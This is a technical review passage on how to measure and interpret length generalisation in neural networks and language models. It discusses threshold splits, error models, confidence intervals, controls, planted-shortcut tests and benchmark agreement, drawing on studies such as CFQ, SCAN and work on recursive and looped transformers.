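The researchers also further trained SmolLM3, an existing language model with 3 billion parameters, on sequences of 4,000 tokens. The table gives the scores out of 100, with dropout at p = 0.3. In the needle test, the model must retrieve one item from a long text.

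| Further training | Needle, 4K tokens | Needle, 8K | Needle, 16K | RULER, 4K | RULER, 8K | RULER, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 100 | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Dropout before normalisation | 100 | 82.2 | 6.2 | 76.1 | 22.5 | 0.9 |
| Dropout after normalisation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 74.1 | 50.6 | 25.5 |

All three models have perfect needle scores at the training length of 4,000 tokens. One fails completely at twice that length, while another stays perfect up to 256,000 tokens, 64 times the training length. On RULER, an experimenter who selected the best model at 4,000 tokens would choose the worst of the three for longer texts.

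Zhou and colleagues found that a dropout rate of 0.2 severely damaged length generalisation on addition. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute this to the usual placement of dropout. Their explanation is plausible, but their main experiments concern retrieval and long documents, not addition.

Work on recurrent models, whose internal state has a fixed size, suggests why longer training can hurt. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) followed an 85-million-parameter Mamba-2 model as it trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens. At first the model also predicted text well beyond that length. It lost this ability only after training on about 13 billion tokens, 7.5 times the amount a common rule recommends for its size.

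Buitrago Ruiz and Gu explain this with the unexplored states hypothesis. In training, the model always starts from an empty state and stops after a fixed number of tokens, so it is trained only on the states that arise within that length. Longer texts produce other states. With enough training, the model overfits to the states that arose in training and handles the others badly.

They tested the hypothesis by starting training sequences from the final state of a different sequence. After 500 such training steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on sequences of 2,000 tokens could process 128,000 tokens without their predictions getting worse. This supports the hypothesis, but the method complicates a threshold split on length, because each training sequence is still short while its initial state already summarises another sequence. Experimenters who use it should therefore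 also report how many tokens the initial state summarises.

Longer training can raise or lower accuracy above the threshold, so the final checkpoint alone may be misleading. The experimenter can plot this accuracy throughout training for every seed, without using the plot to select a model.

### How many times a looped transformer repeats

Looped transformers, such as the universal transformer that did well on SCAN, apply the same layers repeatedly and can loop more times on longer problems. The experimenter has to set the number of loops or choose how the model computes it, and this choice can change the test result.

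In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on problems of length n below 20 and tested them at lengths 20 to 60. Oracle accuracy is the share of problems for which at least one number of loops from 1 to n + 2 gives the right answer, so computing it requires knowing the answer. Policy accuracy uses a stopping rule that does not depend on the answer. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over the test lengths.

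| Loops in training | Addition, oracle | Addition, policy | Copying, oracle | Copying, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 62.3 | 33.0 |
| n | 22.1 | 14.3 | 68.7 | 43.8 |
| Random, within 5 of n | 30.9 | 29.6 | 55.9 | 54.4 |
| Drawn from a learned distribution | 45.0 | 39.2 | 43.2 | 41.3 |

On copying, the networks trained with n loops have the best oracle accuracy, but their policy accuracy is more than 10 points below that of the networks trained with random loop counts. Which method ranks first therefore depends on whether oracle or policy accuracy is reported.

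Oracle accuracy shows whether a network reaches the right answer at any loop count. It would be useless for yes-or-no questions, because a network that kept switching its answer would always be right at some loop count. Trying several loop counts on the test set and reporting the best one also amounts to tuning on the test range, so the experimenter should fix the stopping rule before testing.

Random loop counts in training also made results more consistent across seeds. Over 32 runs on addition, the standard deviation of oracle accuracy was 9.9 points with n loops, 5.9 with random counts and 2.7 with the learned distribution. On copying, the learned distribution gave the smallest spread but also the lowest oracle accuracy.

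### What counts as a right answer

Exact match counts an answer as right only if the whole output is right. For long answers, small differences in per-token accuracy change this score a lot. If errors are independent, a model that gets 99% of tokens right will produce a perfect 100-token answer 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right will do so 90% of the time.

Per-step accuracy is the share of individual steps that are right, which depends on what each step is compared with. Suppose a model keeps a running total of 100 numbers and makes a single mistake at the tenth. Compared with the true totals, 91 of its entries are wrong. But each later entry correctly adds the new number to the model's previous total, so only one entry is wrong if each is checked against the one before it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines step accuracy in the second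 way, which separates new mistakes from the consequences of old ones.

Examining the errors can be more informative than either score. When Zhou and colleagues examined 100-digit sums, leaving out two runs with almost no correct answers, more than 90% of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit. This is close to what independent errors would produce. If errors were independent, a model that got 80% of such sums right would have a single wrong digit in about 89% of its wrong answers. With other position encodings, the models made systematic errors and stopped too early. Exact match counts an answer with one wrong digit and a badly truncated answer as equally wrong.

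If guessing gets easier or harder as complexity changes, the score also needs the chance correction (a − b)/(1 − b), where a is the model's accuracy and b is here the accuracy of guessing. A model with 60% accuracy when choosing between two branches and 36% when choosing between five has a corrected score of 20% in both cases, so the 24-point fall in uncorrected accuracy comes entirely from the lower chance of guessing right.

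Accuracy by bin (a separate score for each value or narrow range of c) is as important above the threshold as below it. An average of 50% between τ and 2τ could come from a model that is right half the time at every length, or from one that is always right up to 1.5τ and always wrong beyond it.

### Do errors occur at a constant rate?

As with the irregular sequences described earlier, exact match can fall with length even if a model treats every step in the same way. Suppose a model trained on problems of up to 20 steps gets 98% of the 20-step problems right. If its errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, a 100-step problem is equivalent to five 20-step problems in a row, and a 200-step problem to ten:

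- at 100 steps: 0.98⁵ = 90%
- at 200 steps: 0.98¹⁰ = 82%

The score at 100 steps would therefore have to fall well below 90%, say to 50%, to suggest that the model's behaviour changed above the threshold.

The same assumption gives the number of steps H at which accuracy falls to a chosen level s. If p is the accuracy per step,

H = ln s / ln p.

With s = 50%, H is 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 steps when p is 99.9%.

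Sinha and colleagues use this formula as an illustration, then show that language models do not follow it. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by the fifteenth turn even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of the tasks. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

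To find out why, they edited the record of earlier turns. Even with an error-free record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the input alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, except in models that wrote out a chain of thought.

With a threshold split, an experimenter can supply a correct partial solution and score only the next step. If the model is as accurate at step 150 as at step 15 when given correct previous steps, but its accuracy falls when it works from its own, its earlier mistakes are causing later ones.

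Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested the constant-rate assumption on five commercial models. The tasks were to replace each letter in a string by the next one in the alphabet, to add long numbers, and to multiply strings of operators from quantum mechanics. Across 19 combinations of model and task version, accuracy always fell faster than independent errors at a constant rate would predict. One formula that fits the results is

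accuracy = exp(−β₀ N α^(N−1)),

where N is the length, β₀ is the initial error rate, and α is the factor by which the error rate grows with each unit of length. If α is 1, the rate is constant. The fitted values ranged from 1.003 to 1.10. With α = 1.01, a model that scored 98% at 20 steps would score 80% at 100 steps and 30% at 200, instead of 90% and 82%. Three other formulas with a sharp fall described the data about as well, so the results do not identify the exact law.

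They also don't fully explain why accuracy falls so fast. Hou and colleagues infer that earlier steps affect later ones. But the same curve could appear if errors were independent within each problem and more frequent in longer problems. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) also rejects the assumption of independent errors at a constant rate. In its model, a token is wrong when an internal error exceeds a fixed limit, and the variance of the largest error grows with length.

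Departures in the other direction are also possible. If 2% of problems contain something that always makes the model fail, and it solves all the rest, accuracy will stay at 98% at every length. So a score above 90% at 100 steps does not mean that the model became more reliable on long problems.

### The margin of error

With n independent test items and a true accuracy of a, the 95% margin of error is approximately

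1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n).

For the bracket study's 124 long test strings and an accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/124) = 0.088, or about 9 points, so the interval runs from 41% to 59%. If two models scored 45% and 55% on separate tests of this size, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a model gets all 124 items right, the formula gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, which Hou and colleagues use, gives a range of 97% to 100% in this case.

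Items also carry less information if they are not independent. Hou and colleagues put ten problems in each prompt, and a model that got one wrong was more likely to get others wrong. They corrected for this by dividing the number of items by a factor that ranged from 1.0 to 5.9. With a factor of 5, 124 items count as only about 25 independent ones, and the margin of error at 50% accuracy grows to about 20 points. This margin reflects only the choice of test items for one trained model. Differences between seeds add uncertainty that can be much larger, as the experiments on addition show.

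### The full-range control

The full-range control, which trains on both sides of the threshold, can help explain a failure as well as check the complexity dimension, provided it has the same settings and number of seeds as the original model and takes the same test. If the control also fails on 100-step problems, the original model's failure gives little information about generalisation, because the task may be too hard for this network or this amount of training. If the control succeeds, the missing training examples explain the difference.

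The control also gives a measured baseline to compare with the constant-rate calculation. Suppose the calculation predicts 90% at 100 steps, the control scores 85%, and the original model scores 60%. Only the 25-point difference between the two models reflects the effect of withholding long examples.

A control model trains on both short and long examples, so it gets fewer short ones than the original model if their training sets are the same size. This could make it worse on short problems and make the comparison harder to interpret. A second control can keep all the short examples and add long ones, although it then trains on more data overall. If both controls perform well on problems above the threshold, the amount of data is unlikely to explain the original model's failure there.

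Işık and Li's experiment shows why the control should be the same model, trained on data that includes the more complex examples. Their network processes a formula in several parallel copies, one for each proposition, which all use the same weights. It therefore needs no new weights for a sixth proposition, and renaming the propositions in a formula only renames them in the answer. They also trained a standard transformer on data that covered up to ten propositions. On the ten-proposition validation set, this transformer scored 87.87%, while their own network, trained on at most five, scored 97.63%. This is strong evidence that their design suits the task, but measuring how much their network lost by not being trained on formulas with more than five propositions would require training it on up to ten as well.

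### Mapping accuracy over two dimensions

When two dimensions vary, a map can show accuracy for each combination. Işık and Li trained on formulas with up to 5 propositions and a length of up to 35, then tested on formulas with up to 10 propositions and a length of up to 50. Their map covers the training range, regions where only one dimension exceeds it, and a region where both do. Their best network averaged 95% over the whole map for propositional logic, but this average includes the training range, so separate scores are still needed.

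A map can also show gaps inside the training range. On a second task, which adds statements about time to the formulas, a comparison model failed on almost all formulas that contained no propositions. These formulas were simpler than most of the training data, but the training set contained only one of them. After Işık and Li added about 200 more, plus extra formulas with one proposition, accuracy in that part of the map rose to the level of the rest of the training range. An average over all formulas below the threshold could easily have hidden this failure, as with the naive graphs.

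Each cell of the map contains at most 100 formulas. At 90% accuracy, the Wilson interval for a full cell runs from 83% to 94%, so small differences between neighbouring cells could easily be due to chance. A boundary that continues across many cells is more informative. If accuracy drops at the same length regardless of the number of propositions, length is probably what limits the model. If it drops at shorter lengths when there are more propositions, length and the number of propositions probably combine to make the task harder, and testing each separately would miss this.

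## What failure above the threshold shows

If a model passes the below-threshold test but fails above τ, and the experimenter can find no confound, four explanations remain. The model may have learned a shortcut. It may have learned the intended rule but make mistakes when applying it many times. The harder examples may need more computation than the model can do. Or several rules may have fitted the training data equally well, so the data did not determine which one to follow.

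The explanations can overlap, since a shortcut can survive training only if the data leave room for it. Each one still predicts something that the others do not:

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Shortcut | The wrong answers match those of a particular rule that the experimenter wrote down beforehand |
| Right rule, unreliable execution | The model's internal steps continue correctly above τ for a while, then deteriorate |
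| Too little capacity | The full-range control fails too, and more layers or written-out steps move the limit |
| Data that fit several rules | Networks of different designs all fit the training data but continue it differently |

### Reading the whole trace or one subproblem

The September 2026 study *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* compares two ways of training the same small transformer (six layers, about 10.65 million parameters). The task is to evaluate expressions in arithmetic modulo 10, which keeps only the last digit of each result. For example, add(square(double(2)), 1) equals 7, because doubling 2 gives 4, the square of 4 ends in 6, and adding 1 gives 7. Some functions call others, and some call themselves repeatedly, so a short expression can take hundreds of tokens to work out. The full record of calls and returned values is called the trace.

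The chain-of-thought model reads and extends the whole trace. The recursive model opens a fresh context for each call, solves that subproblem there and returns only the answer. The expression add(sum_of_squares(2, 3), double(4)) has a trace of 100 tokens, which the recursive model processes in 11 pieces.

The researchers set one threshold at a trace length of 595 tokens and another at a recursion depth of 10, meaning ten calls open at once. They trained both models until each got at least 99% of unseen below-threshold expressions right. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the length split.

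| Trace length ÷ 595 | Recursive model | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3 | 79.0 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6 | 14.2 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6 | 10.6 |
| 2.5 to 3 | 95.7 | 6.2 |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4 | 10.1 |
| over 5 | 76.4 | 9.7 |

At twice the threshold, the chain-of-thought model did about as well as guessing a digit. Errors at a constant rate cannot explain this, because they would have left accuracy near 99% at 1.5 times the threshold. On the depth split, the chain-of-thought model's accuracy fell more steadily as the recursion got deeper, while the recursive model's stayed high.

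The chain-of-thought model probably does not fail above the threshold because it lacks capacity. On a random split of the same kind of expressions, it became nearly perfect once it had enough training data, although that score combines all lengths. The study also proves that a transformer reading the whole trace can pick out the current subproblem and solve it as the recursive model would, with a fixed number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters. The proof assumes an idealised form of attention and does not show that the model's six layers are enough.

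Untrained positions are a more serious worry. Both models used learned position codes, so traces well above the threshold required codes that the chain-of-thought model had not been trained on. The recursive model rarely had this problem because its contexts were short. This difference could account for much of the sharp fall on the length split. The depth split is probably less affected because it did not limit the length of the training traces.

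The researchers also checked whether individual subproblems were larger in the test data than in training. In the length split's training data, no subproblem needed a context of more than 115 tokens. When they kept only the test expressions whose subproblems fit within this limit, the recursive model's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 85.0% in the last bin and hardly changed in the others. Larger subproblems seem to explain some of the model's decline, but judging from the percentages, the last bin held only 72 expressions, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points. In the depth split, no test expression had subproblems larger than those in training.

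This check also shows that the length split is a much easier test for the recursive model, because even in a very long trace, nearly everything the model reads is of a size that appeared in its training data.

### Planting a shortcut

The results by bin do not reveal which rule the chain-of-thought model learned. To find out whether it takes shortcuts when they are available, the researchers planted some. One set of expressions had the form

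add(square(square(Z)), Y),

where Z is a long subexpression with the value z. In training, they chose Y so that the final answer always equalled z. If z is 3, for instance, squaring twice gives 81, which becomes 1, and setting Y to 2 makes the answer 3. A model could then skip the arithmetic and copy z from the trace. In the test they changed Y. With Y = 6 the right answer is 7, but a model that copies still gives 3.

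The recursive model cannot copy z because it receives only the squared result when it computes the final answer. It also cannot work out z from that result, since 1, 3, 7 and 9 all give 1 when squared twice. The study includes six such designs, each with 300 test expressions. On expressions like those in training, the chain-of-thought model scored at least 99.7% in every design. The table shows the results, in per cent, when the planted signal no longer matched the answer.

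| Signal that matched the answer in training | Chain of thought: right | Chain of thought: follows the signal | Recursive model: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value returned deep in the trace | 7.0 | 92.7 | 87.3 |
| A number inside a hidden call | 0.3 | 99.3 | 86.0 |
| The sum of the first three returned values | 10.3 | 88.0 | 95.7 |
| The sum of the last three returned values | 1.0 | 79.7 | 99.7 |
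| The sum of the positions where a call returned 0 | 14.7 | 69.7 | 97.0 |
| Whether the answer's position is odd or even | 9.7 | 90.3 | 99.7 |

This is strong evidence of shortcuts, because a rule specified in advance predicts most of the wrong answers. But it covers only signals that the researchers had planted. The length split contained no planted signal, and the researchers do not identify the rule that the model used there. Hiding the rest of the trace does not always prevent shortcuts. In some variants that the researchers left out of the comparison, the recursive model could recover the hidden value from its input, and so could learn the same shortcut.

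An experimenter with a threshold split can use the same method without planting anything. The experimenter lists plausible shortcuts before the test, computes the answer each would give above τ, and compares these answers with the model's wrong ones.

### When short examples fit more than one rule

The study also gives a simple example without a neural network. The intended rule accepts strings of the form 0ⁿ1ⁿ, which is aⁿbⁿ written with digits. Suppose the training set contains every string of up to four digits. Only 01 and 0011 are acceptable, so a lookup table with these two entries makes no training errors, yet it rejects 000111 and every longer string that the rule accepts. This failure would barely lower the table's accuracy on random strings. Only one of the 64 six-digit strings is acceptable, so the table is right on 98% of them.

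One can object to calling the result a failure, because other rules always fit the training range too. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, illustrate this with a quiz question: if f(3) is 6, what is f(4)? The answer is 8 if f doubles its input, 7 if f adds three, and 6 if f is constant, and for any other answer there is also a function that fits.

They tested what networks do in this position by training them on one example, a string of l a's paired with a string of l b's. They then gave the networks strings up to ten symbols shorter or longer, and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. More than 97% of the transformers wrote l b's whatever the input. With l = 40, all the LSTMs without attention wrote as many b's as there were a's, but with l = 10 none of them did so consistently.

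In another experiment, the single example paired l a's with 2l b's. When l was 10, 95% of the same LSTMs had learned to add ten symbols. When l was 20, 94% had learned to double the length. Both rules were consistent with the networks' training data. The design of the networks and the length of the example determined how the networks generalised.

One reply to the objection is that a learner should prefer the simplest rule that fits. Ray Solomonoff made this precise in his 1964 theory of induction, in which the learner chooses the continuation that the shortest programs produce. For 0ⁿ1ⁿ, the reply works only if τ is high enough. A list of two strings may well be shorter than a program for the general rule, but at τ = 100 the list has 50 strings and the program is the same length.

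Which rule is simpler also depends on the learner. Kharitonov and Chaabouni measured how much information it takes to transmit the answers under each rule to someone training the same kind of network. For transformers, the constant rule took less than 12 units and the counting rule took more than 113. For LSTMs without attention and l = 40, the constant rule took 97.5 units and the counting rule took 0.01.

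There is a mathematical guarantee for learners that prefer simple rules, but it does not extend above the threshold. If the learner picks a rule that takes b bits to describe and fits all n training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate is at most

(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With a 1,000-bit rule, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the error rate is at most 0.7%. This bound holds only for new examples from the training distribution. On that distribution, a shortcut with a shorter description than the intended rule has an even lower bound on its error rate.

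*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* gives a different reply, based on invariance. If the right answer depends on only part of the input, changing the rest should not change the model's prediction. A model that has this property and is right in training will also be right whenever the same relevant part appears in a longer trace. The paper also proves a negative result. Suppose the chain-of-thought model learns a rule with a shorter description than any rule that fits the data using only the relevant part. The model then answers at least one subproblem correctly inside a training trace but wrongly when the same subproblem appears alone. An experimenter can test for this by presenting subproblems on their own.

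Invariance requires someone to know which parts of the input are irrelevant, so it does not help with 0ⁿ1ⁿ, where every digit matters. It also does not address subproblems that are themselves new.

Many tasks have a stated rule. Addition, for example, is defined for numbers of every length, so a wrong 100-digit sum is wrong even if the training data were consistent with the model's answer. Such failures show that the model cannot be relied on for long sums, but they do not show that it drew a poor inference from its examples, because the experimenter knew the rule and the model may have had only the examples. The safest conclusion is that this network, trained on this range, did not learn the intended rule.

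### Outputs that keep to the training length

Sometimes the training data clearly didn't determine what a model should do outside the range it was trained on. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, the models transform strings of letters by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet or moving the first letter to the end. They write the intermediate string before the answer. Models trained only on four-letter strings got 100% of those right and 0% of strings with two, three, five or six letters.

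In one failure, the model was given IGLLQ and should have written VTYYD and then TYYDV. Instead it wrote TYY and then TYYV, an answer four letters long, like all those it had produced in training. Another model, trained on two-step problems, was given a one-step problem whose answer was NNOQ. It wrote a longer string ending in NNOQ, then applied the step again and returned to the original letters.

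Neither too little capacity nor a build-up of small errors can explain failures on strings shorter than those in training. The training data were consistent with both "write four letters" and "write as many letters as the input has". Performance at other lengths improved when the researchers packed the training text into segments that exposed the model to a range of lengths.

The researchers trained networks with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch, and also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on two-step problems. Both fine-tuned models scored 100% on two-step problems and 0% on one-step problems. On three-step problems, they scored 0% and 0.26%. The researchers conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is mostly pattern matching, but the fine-tuning results support the narrower claim that long fine-tuning on problems with the same number of steps teaches a model to produce that number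 of steps. We can learn little from these results about a model trained on problems with many different numbers of steps.

### Longer routes on familiar maps

Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a wider training range in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*. They first trained eight-layer transformers on random walks over several grid maps so that the models learned which places were connected. They then fine-tuned the models on shortest routes of up to 20 moves on one of the maps. Given a start and a goal, the model had to output the moves without intermediate reasoning.

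The models found over 90% of shortest routes of up to 20 moves on the other maps, but their success fell sharply on longer routes, even on the map used for fine-tuning. Untrained sequence positions are unlikely to be the cause, because the random walks were much longer than any fine-tuning route.

To find out why, the researchers cut each long route into two parts, both within the training range, and asked the model for each part separately.

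| | 21 to 30 moves | 31 to 40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Whole route right | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Both parts right | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route right, if both parts are right | 81.1% | 58.9% |

The harder parts in longer routes explain little of the decline. If the last figure had stayed at 81.1%, the model would have solved about 71% of the longest routes in the table instead of 53%. The larger effect is that a model that can solve each part often fails to produce the whole, which Tong and colleagues call recursive instability.

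That describes the failure without fully explaining it. The model could be applying the right rule unreliably, or it could depend on something that works only up to 20 moves. On routes of up to 20 moves, a probe of the model's activations estimated the remaining distance to the goal with 86% accuracy in the best layer. If the model uses such an estimate to choose its moves, a goal 35 moves away would be outside the range it was trained on, though both parts of the route would be within it. Supplying the correct first 15 moves would help test this. If the model usually finishes the route from there, its trouble is with the distance to the goal, not the number of moves already made.

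The model seems to fail repeatedly on the same routes. If failures on the longest routes were independent, each with a probability of 47%, ten attempts would include at least one right answer 99.9% of the time. Choosing the shortest of ten sampled routes did raise success, but accuracy still fell with length in much the same way. This selection may have missed some right answers, however. Reinforcement learning did not help, and never beat the best fine-tuned model.

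The networks had enough capacity to handle routes of 30 moves, because adding routes of 32 or 34 moves, which made up about 1% of the training data, raised success at 30 moves to nearly 90%. Adding many more routes of 22 or 24 moves, up to 12% of the data, helped only a little, and adding routes of 80 moves made performance worse. These results come from small networks on artificial maps. Tong and colleagues also tested a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, but they were studying the choice of training data rather than length.

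### The right steps, carried out unreliably

The best evidence that a model has learned the right procedure comes from inside the network. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) studied small looped transformers. In one task, the model gets a starting entity and a list of relations to follow, and has to name the entity it reaches. The training inputs had at most 12 tokens.

In one of the two designs, the network stores the current entity at the position where it will answer, and on each loop it reads the next relation in the list. Liang and colleagues tested this by replacing the stored entity with one from another example. The network then applied the next relation from the original list to the new entity, including at steps beyond the training length.

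They also found an internal signal that marks a relation as ready for use. On 20-token inputs, the network normally got the 14th step right 93.8% of the time. When they replaced that relation's internal state with the state it has after use, accuracy fell to 9.4%. Adding back the "ready" signal, which they had estimated from steps 5 to 11, restored accuracy to 93.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. The network therefore used the same mechanism above the threshold as below it.

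On still longer inputs, the stored entity and the signal both deteriorated and the network rarely recovered from a mistake, so the failure here comes from unreliable execution. The evidence is unusually direct, but it comes from networks with only three blocks and two attention heads per block. Liang and colleagues also found that networks sometimes gave the right answer without representing every intermediate entity, so correct answers above the threshold do not always come from this mechanism.

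*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that on a task with exact rules, such as addition, any accuracy below 100% proves that the model learned a statistical pattern instead of the rule. This is reasonable if learning a rule means giving the right answer at every length. But networks that fail for different reasons need different remedies. More stable internal states might fix a network that repeats the right step until its stored values degrade, while a network that copies a number from the wrong place needs training data in which copying that number gives the wrong answer.

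### Telling a lack of capacity from a failure to learn

A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps before producing a token. If a task needs more steps than that, and the model isn't allowed to write them down, no choice of training examples will help. The obvious way to test for this limit is with the full-range control, a model trained on examples from both sides of the threshold.

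*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) shows why a failed control is not conclusive. It tests whether language models can find a path through a graph without writing out their reasoning. After fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B solved problems that required planning five steps ahead, but did no better than chance at six. However, models that learned a strategy on shallower problems could sometimes carry it out at depths they could not learn from direct training. The control can therefore fail at a depth the network has the capacity to handle, because training on final answers alone does not teach it the strategy.

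The opposite mistake is to assume that a network will learn whatever it has the capacity to do. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) describes a "selection gap", in which some attention pattern works on long inputs, but fitting the short inputs does not select it. To argue convincingly for a capacity limit, an experimenter would need to try several training methods, including one that progresses gradually from easy to hard examples, and show that the limit moves when the network has more layers or is allowed to write out its steps.

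The training range of a large commercial model is usually unknown. In *LLM-BabyBench* (2025), a test of planning in grid worlds, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 97% of the tasks whose solutions were in the shortest third and 38% of those in the longest third, on grids of the same size. Any of the four explanations could account for this gap, and nobody outside Anthropic can say where τ would lie.

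## What success above the threshold shows

Suppose a model trained on lists of up to 20 numbers finds the smallest number in each of 1,000 random lists of 40. With 95% confidence, its true error rate on such lists is below about 0.3%. This bound applies only to lists of 40 numbers drawn in the same way as the test lists, so it does not extend to lists of 400, lists with unusual contents, or similar problems written by people.

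If errors occurred at a constant rate per number, an error rate of 0.3% on lists of 40 would become about 3% on lists of 400. Some mechanisms break down more suddenly. A transformer's attention gives each position a weight proportional to e^s, where s is its score. If the smallest number scores 4 points higher than the second smallest, it outweighs up to 54 copies of the second smallest, because e⁴ is about 54.6. That lead is always enough in a list of 40, but may not be in a list of 400. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in general, the smallest number needs a lead of more than log n to outweigh n copies.

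### Right at every length but not on every list

Gatmiry and colleagues mainly studied sorting. They trained two-layer transformers on lists of 16 different whole numbers until the models made no errors at that length, then switched off the second attention layer. Some models still sorted perfectly while others got almost every list wrong, so the two groups had learned different methods. The models that needed only one attention layer failed on longer lists, but those that used both stayed almost perfect up to lists of 256, which contained every number in the vocabulary.

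The gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted list explain this. If K numbers come from the range 1 to N, the average gap is (N + 1)/(K + 1). With N = 256, this is about 15 for lists of 16, 4 for lists of 64 and 1 for lists of 256. Longer lists therefore have smaller gaps, which the one-layer method handles badly.

Under a split on length, the models that use both layers would count as complete successes. But when Gatmiry and colleagues tested lists with one large gap, every model handled gaps up to some size and failed abruptly beyond it. Testing on longer lists would not have exposed this weakness, because large gaps become rarer as lists get longer, and a list of all 256 numbers has none.

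Success at sorting is also a poor predictor of success at closely related tasks. Finding the smallest number is the first step of sorting, but on that task the models that used both layers generalised worse than those that used one.

### How far length tests agree

If length generalisation were a single ability, different length tests should rank models in roughly the same order. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) tested this in *The Validity of Evaluation Results* with six models and four datasets. SCAN and COGS contain rule-generated sentences, while people wrote the questions in GeoQuery (about US geography) and Spider (about many databases). Of the models, T5 and BART are language models pretrained on large amounts of text, and Neural-BTG is designed for compositional generalisation. The table shows percentage accuracy on the length splits.

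| Model | SCAN | COGS | GeoQuery | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, reading in one direction | 15.3 | 20.7 | 18.5 | 12.7 |
| LSTM, reading in both directions | 11.8 | 24.9 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Transformer | 0.0 | 28.7 | 22.0 | 17.5 |
| T5 | 14.1 | 37.9 | 41.1 | 35.4 |
| BART | 0.7 | 34.1 | 36.1 | 7.4 |
| Neural-BTG | 0.0 | 20.5 | 20.7 | 14.0 |

They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the models two at a time. Six models form 15 pairs. If two tests put the same model of a pair ahead, the pair counts as an agreement, and otherwise as a disagreement. Without ties, the correlation is

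(agreements − disagreements) / number of pairs,

which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. COGS and GeoQuery agree on 12 pairs and disagree on 3, which gives 0.6. The published value is 0.54, probably because it also reflects differences between training runs. SCAN and GeoQuery agree on seven pairs and disagree on seven, with one tie, and their published value is −0.09.

The average over all six pairs of datasets is 0.16, which means that two datasets put about 58% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Repeating the test with different random seeds gave an average of 0.76, so variation between runs explains only part of the disagreement.

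With only six models, two unrelated rankings would reach 0.6 or more about 7% of the time, so the individual values are uncertain. Some disagreement may also come from how length is measured, since the SCAN split uses output length, while Sun and colleagues describe length splits in general as divisions by input length. More importantly, no score in the table exceeds 42%. The rankings mostly compare models that fail, so they cannot show whether a model that masters one length test would master another.

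Sun and colleagues also compared 18 splits of these datasets, including random splits and splits that withhold particular combinations. Agreement averaged 0.54 between two splits of human-written data, but only 0.19 between a split of human-written data and a split of generated data. A good result on an artificial language is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will handle text that people write.

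### Longer questions and new combinations

A model that succeeds on longer examples can still fail on new combinations of familiar parts. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset, CFQ, to compare these two challenges. It contains 239,357 generated questions, mostly about films, each paired with the database query that the model has to write.

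In the output-length split, the model trains on queries with at most 7 constraints (conditions an answer must satisfy) and is tested on queries with more. In the input-length split, it trains on questions whose grammatical trees have at most 19 leaves (roughly the words and names in the question) and is tested on longer questions.

The third method, maximum compound divergence (MCD), has no threshold. Keysers and colleagues call the individual rules that generate a question its atoms, and the combinations of those rules its compounds. An MCD split keeps atoms about equally common in the training and test sets while making the compounds in the two sets as different as possible. An algorithm builds both sets one example at a time, choosing examples that bring the differences in atoms and compounds closer to their targets.

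The divergence between training frequencies p and test frequencies q is

1 − Σ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α),

with α = 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. The low value for compounds makes it matter most whether a compound occurs in training at all. Suppose there are two compounds, with shares of 10% and 90% in the test set. If their training shares are 90% and 10%, the compound divergence is only 0.15. If the second compound never occurs in training, it rises to 0.87.

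| CFQ split | Atom divergence | Compound divergence | Average output length, training ÷ test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.01 |
| Output length | 0.033 | 0.176 | 0.49 |
| Input length | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.58 |
| MCD (three splits) | 0.020 | 0.694 to 0.713 | 0.73 to 0.84 |

The three networks in the study, an LSTM and two kinds of transformer, scored 97% to 99% on random splits but only 15% to 19% on the MCD splits. All three failed on the question "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?", where M0 and M1 stand for film titles. The training data included 1,432 questions that joined two verbs in this way and 909 that joined two objects, but none that did both. Keysers and colleagues show an incorrect query that leaves out the condition that the director edited M1.

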